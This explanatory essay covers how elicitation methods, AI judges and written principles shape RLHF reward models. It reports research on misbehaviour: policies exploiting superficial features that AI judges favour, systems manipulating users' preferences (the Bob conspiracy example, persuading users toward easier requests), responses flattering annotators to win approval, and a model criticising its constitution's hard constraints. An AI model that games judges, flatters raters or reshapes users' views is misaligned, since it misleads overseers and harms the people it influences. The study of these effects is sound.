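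Bansal and colleagues' evaluation results are better evidence that the procedure matters. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 responses from a small language model. They then measured how often people judged the selected responses better than those of a stronger model. When people ranked the responses, selecting with the ranking-trained model raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, while selecting with the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. Training on rankings therefore had a clear advantage only when people evaluated the responses by ranking them.

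Later work has focused more on AI judges, which now often replace human annotators. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a worse response could win by including superficial features that the judge favours. Adding these features reversed about 35% of verdicts when judges compared two responses, but only 9% when they scored each response separately. This is a good reason to use separate scores when the model in training could learn to exploit the judge, but it doesn't show that separate scores are closer to what people want.

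### What the remedies cost

Developers can start by recording how they asked for each answer and giving that information to the reward model. The model then learns a score r(x, y, c) for response y to prompt x under elicitation procedure c, instead of r(x, y). In the opening example, it would learn a gap of +1.39 for choices and −0.85 for prices. Developers may even want to deliberately use several procedures. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

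This approach leaves less data for each procedure. Training the language model also requires a single score, so someone still has to choose a value of c or a set of weights. That choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

A simpler adjustment for unreliable annotators can't do the same job. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models that give each annotator j her own parameter, β_j. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that she prefers the first response becomes

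1 / (1 + exp(−β_j(s1 − s2))).

When β_j is near zero, she picks almost at random, and when it is large, she almost always picks the response with the higher score. But a positive β_j changes only the size of the gap between the scores, not which score is higher, so it cannot explain why A leads under choice and B leads under pricing.

Repeating and rewording items can show where the procedure affects the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check this before deciding how to combine answers, because combining them makes sense only if they are preferences. Large effects take few answers to detect. A developer needs about a dozen answers under each procedure for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 30% at the usual level of significance. She needs about 1,600 under each to detect a difference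 between 55% and 50%. Developers can therefore check a few important questions thoroughly, but it isn't practical to check every pair in a large data set this way.

If developers let people abstain, they have to decide how to treat the abstentions. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 can't tell. If developers drop the 60, they measure only people who have a preference, and A wins 75% of the remaining answers, a reward gap of 1.10. If they count each abstention as half a vote for each side, they include everyone, and A wins 60%, a gap of 0.41. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training on rankings, although 47% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons were ties. They also recorded a tie when the model changed its pick after they swapped the order of the responses, so some ties were not judgments that the responses were equal.

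Developers could also give annotators time, information and a chance to discuss a question before they judge it. But an annotator who spends ten minutes on each comparison makes only one-twentieth as many as one who spends 30 seconds. The information annotators get may also affect their conclusions, so developers would need to try more than one briefing. And slow judgment isn't always better. A reader's immediate reaction is probably the right test of a joke, but not of advice about whether to have an operation.

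The remaining option is to choose a procedure openly to suit the purpose. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of users who say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Their answers may be enough to learn what users would enjoy, but to decide what the model should do, developers might give copyright holders a veto. For judgments about harm, they might rely on the people it would affect most. Developers would have to defend these choices to people who would have chosen differently, but they would be making a choice anyway, if only by deciding how many answers of each kind to collect.

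### Standards instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and propose a three-stage model of this. A person evaluates her options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs the results against one another where she can, and then decides. The fifteen reactions in Byrnes's imagined brain recording would belong to the first stage.

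People may sometimes be unable to settle on any weights. Tan and colleagues mention someone who has to choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, because it must score one option higher or score both the same.

In RLHF, annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they like it. Tan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already trains models to meet standards for a particular role, even though developers describe it as learning preferences. They want developers to do this deliberately, using standards negotiated by the people affected. For example, a good assistant would help someone understand a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer.

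If the target is a standard that people have yet to agree on, a device with a wider channel can't read it, because nobody has it in their head. The elicitation procedure still matters, because annotators have to judge whether a reply meets the standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators had wide discretion over what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and often differed. But people can argue about a standard. Two doctors can give reasons for thinking that a reply would or wouldn't help a patient, but they have less to discuss if one of them simply likes it more.

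Tan and colleagues also see a danger in reward models that depend on context, which would include the r(x, y, c) described above if the system could affect c after deployment. A system that adds up its rewards over time has a reason to bring about contexts with high rewards, for instance by persuading a user to make requests that are easier to satisfy. Tan and colleagues suggest designing systems that compare outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts, so that no sequence counts as better than another, but say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

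### When the system can change the answers

An AI system that talks to someone every day may affect what she wants, whereas a question put to an annotator affects one answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's way of evaluating things, θ, can change in response to what the system does.

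In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he dislikes them, and seeing one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that shows him a theory at each of H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

That comes to 800 over ten steps. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks have a similar incentive.

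Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it. Using Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but the same approach would harm Derek, in another example. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

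Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find a problem with each:

| What the system aims for | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's approval at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Her approval at the end | Her views before the system influenced her don't count |
| Approval by her original standards | It can lock in views she would have outgrown, or make her miserable |
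| Approval by the standards she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve them, and can still influence her badly |
| Her approval at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Her approval of the next step only | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Approval by one set of standards that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
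| A result at least as good as doing nothing by every standard she could come to hold | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They place the usual form of RLHF in the second row, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response that flatters or misleads them can win their approval, even if they would have disapproved of it beforehand.

Unlimited access to Bob's brain would reveal θ at every moment, but Carroll and colleagues explain that letting the system observe θ doesn't settle which version of Bob should count. Comparing rewards doesn't settle this either. Suppose the system shows Bob evidence against one of his prejudices, and he resents this at first but later values it. The rewards could be exactly the same, but most people would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a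 theory of which preferences count when someone changes.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond by making the influence itself the thing to control. They argue that it is neither avoidable nor always bad, and that eliciting a preference already helps to form it. In their model, the world x, a person's preferences θ and her beliefs b all change together:

(x, θ, b) at the next step depends on (x, θ, b, a, m) now.

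Here a is what the AI system does, and m is how it presents information and asks questions. Designers and institutions control m, so under this model they are responsible for the elicitation procedure in a way they aren't under ordinary reward modelling.

Kanwal and Tran then limit what the system may do to people. One limit is on conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. D measures this conflict at each step, and the system must keep the total, possibly discounted for later steps, below a tolerance ε. Another limit is on how much the person would regret what happened, looking back at the end.

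This second limit has the same weakness as the second row of the table, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back with satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran intend to add protection against manipulation, but someone would have to decide which changes count as manipulation and choose D and ε. Although the paper describes preferences as constructed, the target in its formulas is a person's "true experienced well-being", which the system can only estimate. That assumes there is a fact about the person's well-being, even if there is none about their preferences. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, but it identifies a quantity that ordinary RLHF leaves out, which is how much a system changes the people it learns from.

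### Written principles and AI feedback

Leading developers no longer depend only on human comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues note that these developers widely use language models in place of human annotators to produce training data and evaluate the results. Anthropic combines a written constitution with other methods. Tan and colleagues describe the original version of this approach, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and developers then train it on the revisions. People still take part, since Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, has a section on crowd workers.

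Written principles avoid the problem in the opening example because nobody has to infer them from a mixture of choices and prices. Anyone can read a principle, object to it and propose a different one. But the people who wrote it might have written something else after a different discussion. The design of the process matters more when members of the public help write the principles.

Developers also have to decide how to apply the principles. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" are both reasonable, but neither specifies how much of one to give up for the other, and the two halves of HH-RLHF show how much depends on that tradeoff. If an AI judge applies the principles, developers must also choose whether it compares responses or scores them separately, a choice that made such a difference in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment. Replacing annotators with a model can make the procedure more uniform,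 but any effect of the procedure's wording will then be the same in every label.

Writing a rule down doesn't end disagreement about it either. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the constitution's requirement to obey hard constraints even when the model considers them unethical. Developers could treat such criticism as a training failure or as a reason to reconsider the rule. Either way, they know which rule is in dispute, whereas a developer who pools choices and prices may never learn that there is a disagreement.
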